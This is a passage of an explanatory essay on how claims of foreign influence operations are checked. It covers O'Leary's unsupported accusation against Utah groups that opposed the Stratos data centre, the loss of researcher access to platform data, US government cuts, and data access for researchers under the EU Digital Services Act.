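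Security vendors have an interest too, because an alarming discovery advertises their services. Campaigners on the other side can also gain from an accusation. The Midas Project, which exposed the accounts that defended Nvidia, is a watchdog that criticises AI companies. An interest is a reason to ask for evidence that someone else can check, though it doesn't make a claim false.

A finding deserves more weight when it goes against the interest of the person reporting it. Darren Linvill helps lead a centre at Clemson University that looks for foreign influence campaigns. Asked about a coordinated Chinese effort against data centres, he said, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had little need for them because so many Americans already opposed data centres.

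### The "cells" in Utah

*The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR investigation published by WNYC, describes an accusation made without adequate evidence. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, was backing Stratos, a data centre project planned for about 40,000 acres of Utah. Local opposition grew after a council approved the project in May 2026. O'Leary told Fox News that his team had examined IP addresses and found "two cells" in Utah working for the Chinese government. He named the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the political consultancy Elevate Strategies, along with several current and former employees.

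Both organisations denied it. Even if O'Leary's team had the right IP addresses, the addresses would be weak evidence, because one in Utah mostly suggests that the user is in Utah. The Alliance's communications director said O'Leary had also claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the Alliance's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years. Those documents can't rule out a payment in 2026, but O'Leary did not answer NPR's requests for comment.

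An innocent group can do little more than deny such a charge and disclose its finances, so the accuser has to supply the evidence. The Alliance made light of the accusation in a fundraising video that featured a hammer and sickle, but an employee with a security clearance or a pending visa application might have taken it more seriously.

False accusations also draw attention away from the original dispute. The Alliance had filed a lawsuit for five residents who said that nobody had adequately consulted them about Stratos. Whether they are right depends on how officials handled the approval, even if Chinese bots repeat their complaint. The Inquirer's *You hate data centers. They think you could be a terrorist* (2026) argues that police as well as politicians now treat such critics as possible terrorists or foreign agents. When an accuser credits China with a protest that residents organised,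 any real operator can report the protest to its client as a success.

O'Leary eventually agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size, after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

### Who can still check

Outsiders have long had trouble checking platforms' attributions. Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies covert threats, summarised a 2022 study which found that platforms typically say who ran a network when they remove it but rarely share the evidence. For several years, Twitter partly made up for this by giving researchers the posts it had removed.

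In October 2022, Twitter (now X) released data on six networks aimed at the US midterm elections and linked three to China and three to Iran. The Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab published their analysis within a week. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84% had received no likes. If X released the posts of the 200 accounts in the same way, researchers could find out whether anyone had noticed them.

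Outside researchers can also follow a network from one platform to another. In 2023, Meta named 90 X accounts connected with Chinese and Russian networks. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* examines what those accounts did before and after Meta named them. Stanford's observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations before this work ended in 2024.

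The US government has also cut back. Lesser (2025) reports that within about a year it shut down the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and effectively dismantled a similar centre for the intelligence agencies. He says it is unclear who, if anyone, is now responsible for countering such operations, and he wants the government to rebuild this capacity. Before these cuts, US agencies made almost half of the first 40 or so attributions that DFRLab's tracker recorded for the 2024 election. Some of the agencies' attributions relied on confidential evidence, and they were generally less well documented than the platforms' own.

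Critics accused these bodies of censorship. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, said the Global Engagement Center had been "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, through a partnership that the Stanford observatory had started. DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replies that the centre sent it 15 relevant tips, that 13 of them mentioned foreign state media, and that none asked for anyone's removal. The partnership passed nine of the tips to platforms, which ignored some of what it sent. DiResta is defending her own work, but readers can check her count against the documents, which a congressman had published three years earlier.

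Her reply does not answer every objection. A platform may feel pressured by a government-backed tip even if nobody asks it to delete anything. In 2023, Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department, alleging that the centre had supported companies whose ratings drove advertisers away from the outlets. These concerns about a government's influence over domestic speech are serious, but they apply much less to Stanford's takedown analyses, because the platforms had already removed the accounts.

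Rogers welcomed X's announcement as a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure". DiResta answered that Twitter and Stanford used to do exactly that. Unlike X, Twitter gave outsiders the data to test its claims.

Researchers can also get data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must let qualifying researchers use public data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. For private data, researchers apply through a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The platform can object if access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

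The research must concern risks in the EU, so a team studying an argument about American electricity bills would need to show a European connection. The law doesn't automatically cover the ChatGPT logs behind OpenAI's report. Smith and colleagues note that platforms further restricted researchers' access in 2024 and 2025, when the law was already in force. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to give researchers access to public data.
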